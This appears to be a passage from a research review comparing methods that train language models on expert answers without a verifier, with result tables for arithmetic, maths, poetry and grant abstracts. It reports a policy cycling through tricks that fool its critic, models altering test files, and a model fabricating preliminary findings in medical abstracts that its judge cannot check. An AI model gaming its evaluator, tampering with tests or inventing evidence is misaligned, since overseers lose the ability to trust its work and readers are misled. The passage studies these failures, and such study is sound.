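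In the arithmetic and mathematics experiments, the critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0 for a mistake, so it does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. When the two answers are equally good, the tie option gives the policy a steady 0.6 instead of a reward that depends on the critic's guess.

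Cai and colleagues compared RARO with training on a true verifier and with several methods that, like RARO, use only the experts' answers.

| Task | Model size | True verifier | RARO | Best other method without a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (make 24 from four numbers) | 1.5 billion | 57.7% | 54.4% | 40.7% |
| DeepMath (general mathematics) | 1.5 billion | 50.9% | 41.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepMath | 7 billion | 66.2% | 57.5% | 49.3% |
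| Poetry (win rate against published poems) | 7 billion | – | 25.0% | 5.9% |

RARO nearly matched the verifier on Countdown but fell about nine points short on DeepMath. This makes sense, because checking a sum is much easier than finding one, while checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem again. The poetry result relies on GPT-5 as the judge.

Cai and colleagues tested training without a replay buffer. The policy cycled through tricks that each fooled the critic for a while, and after about 300 steps the critic's reward swung severely. Eventually the critic labeled every comparison a tie, and learning stopped. The smaller DeepMath model reached 35.4% accuracy without the buffer and 41.3% with it. This is good evidence that the buffer matters, at least for this method. Even with the buffer, rewards kept oscillating in the poetry experiment.

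#### Larger judges

The VARL discriminator didn't improve bug fixing by itself, whereas RARO's critic taught arithmetic. This may be because RARO's critic reasons before it decides. When Cai and colleagues removed the reasoning, the critic always declared a tie. But in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) got good results from judges that don't reason, provided the judges were large enough. Like VARL, their method rewards each output with the judge's probability that it came from the examples, but it doesn't use a verifier. They tested it on multiplying four-digit numbers and on their own version of Countdown-Code, in which a failed attempt still earns 0.2.

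| Reward | Multiplication (accuracy) | Countdown-Code (average reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 93.8% | 0.858 |
| Verifier × judge of the generator's size, as in VARL | 92.5% | 0.854 |
| Judge alone, generator's size | 86.1% | 0.718 |
| Judge alone, larger | 94.9% | 0.878 |

The generators had 0.6 billion parameters for multiplication and 1.7 billion for Countdown-Code, and the larger judges had 4 billion and 32 billion. The VARL discriminator was a copy of its generator, so its size may have been part of the problem in bug fixing.

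Bou and colleagues trained the judge-only models for longer than the others, and their small leads over the verifier are within the margin of error. For Countdown-Code, the judge's prompt also included the rules for a valid solution and whether the model had altered the test file, so the judge didn't have to work out what counts as correct from the examples alone.

Multiplying by the judge's score brought no benefit over the verifier alone here, because all of the examples were honest, the model rarely tampered with the test, and short arithmetic answers have little style to match.

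They then applied the method to a task with no verifier, training a 32-billion-parameter model to write abstracts for US medical research grants from their titles. Biomedical researchers compared its abstracts with real ones and mistook the generated abstract for the real one 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. Five language models made the same mistake about 35% of the time. The later abstracts often supported their hypotheses with preliminary findings, as real applications do. But the model had been given only a title, so it had made up the findings, and the judge could not check them.
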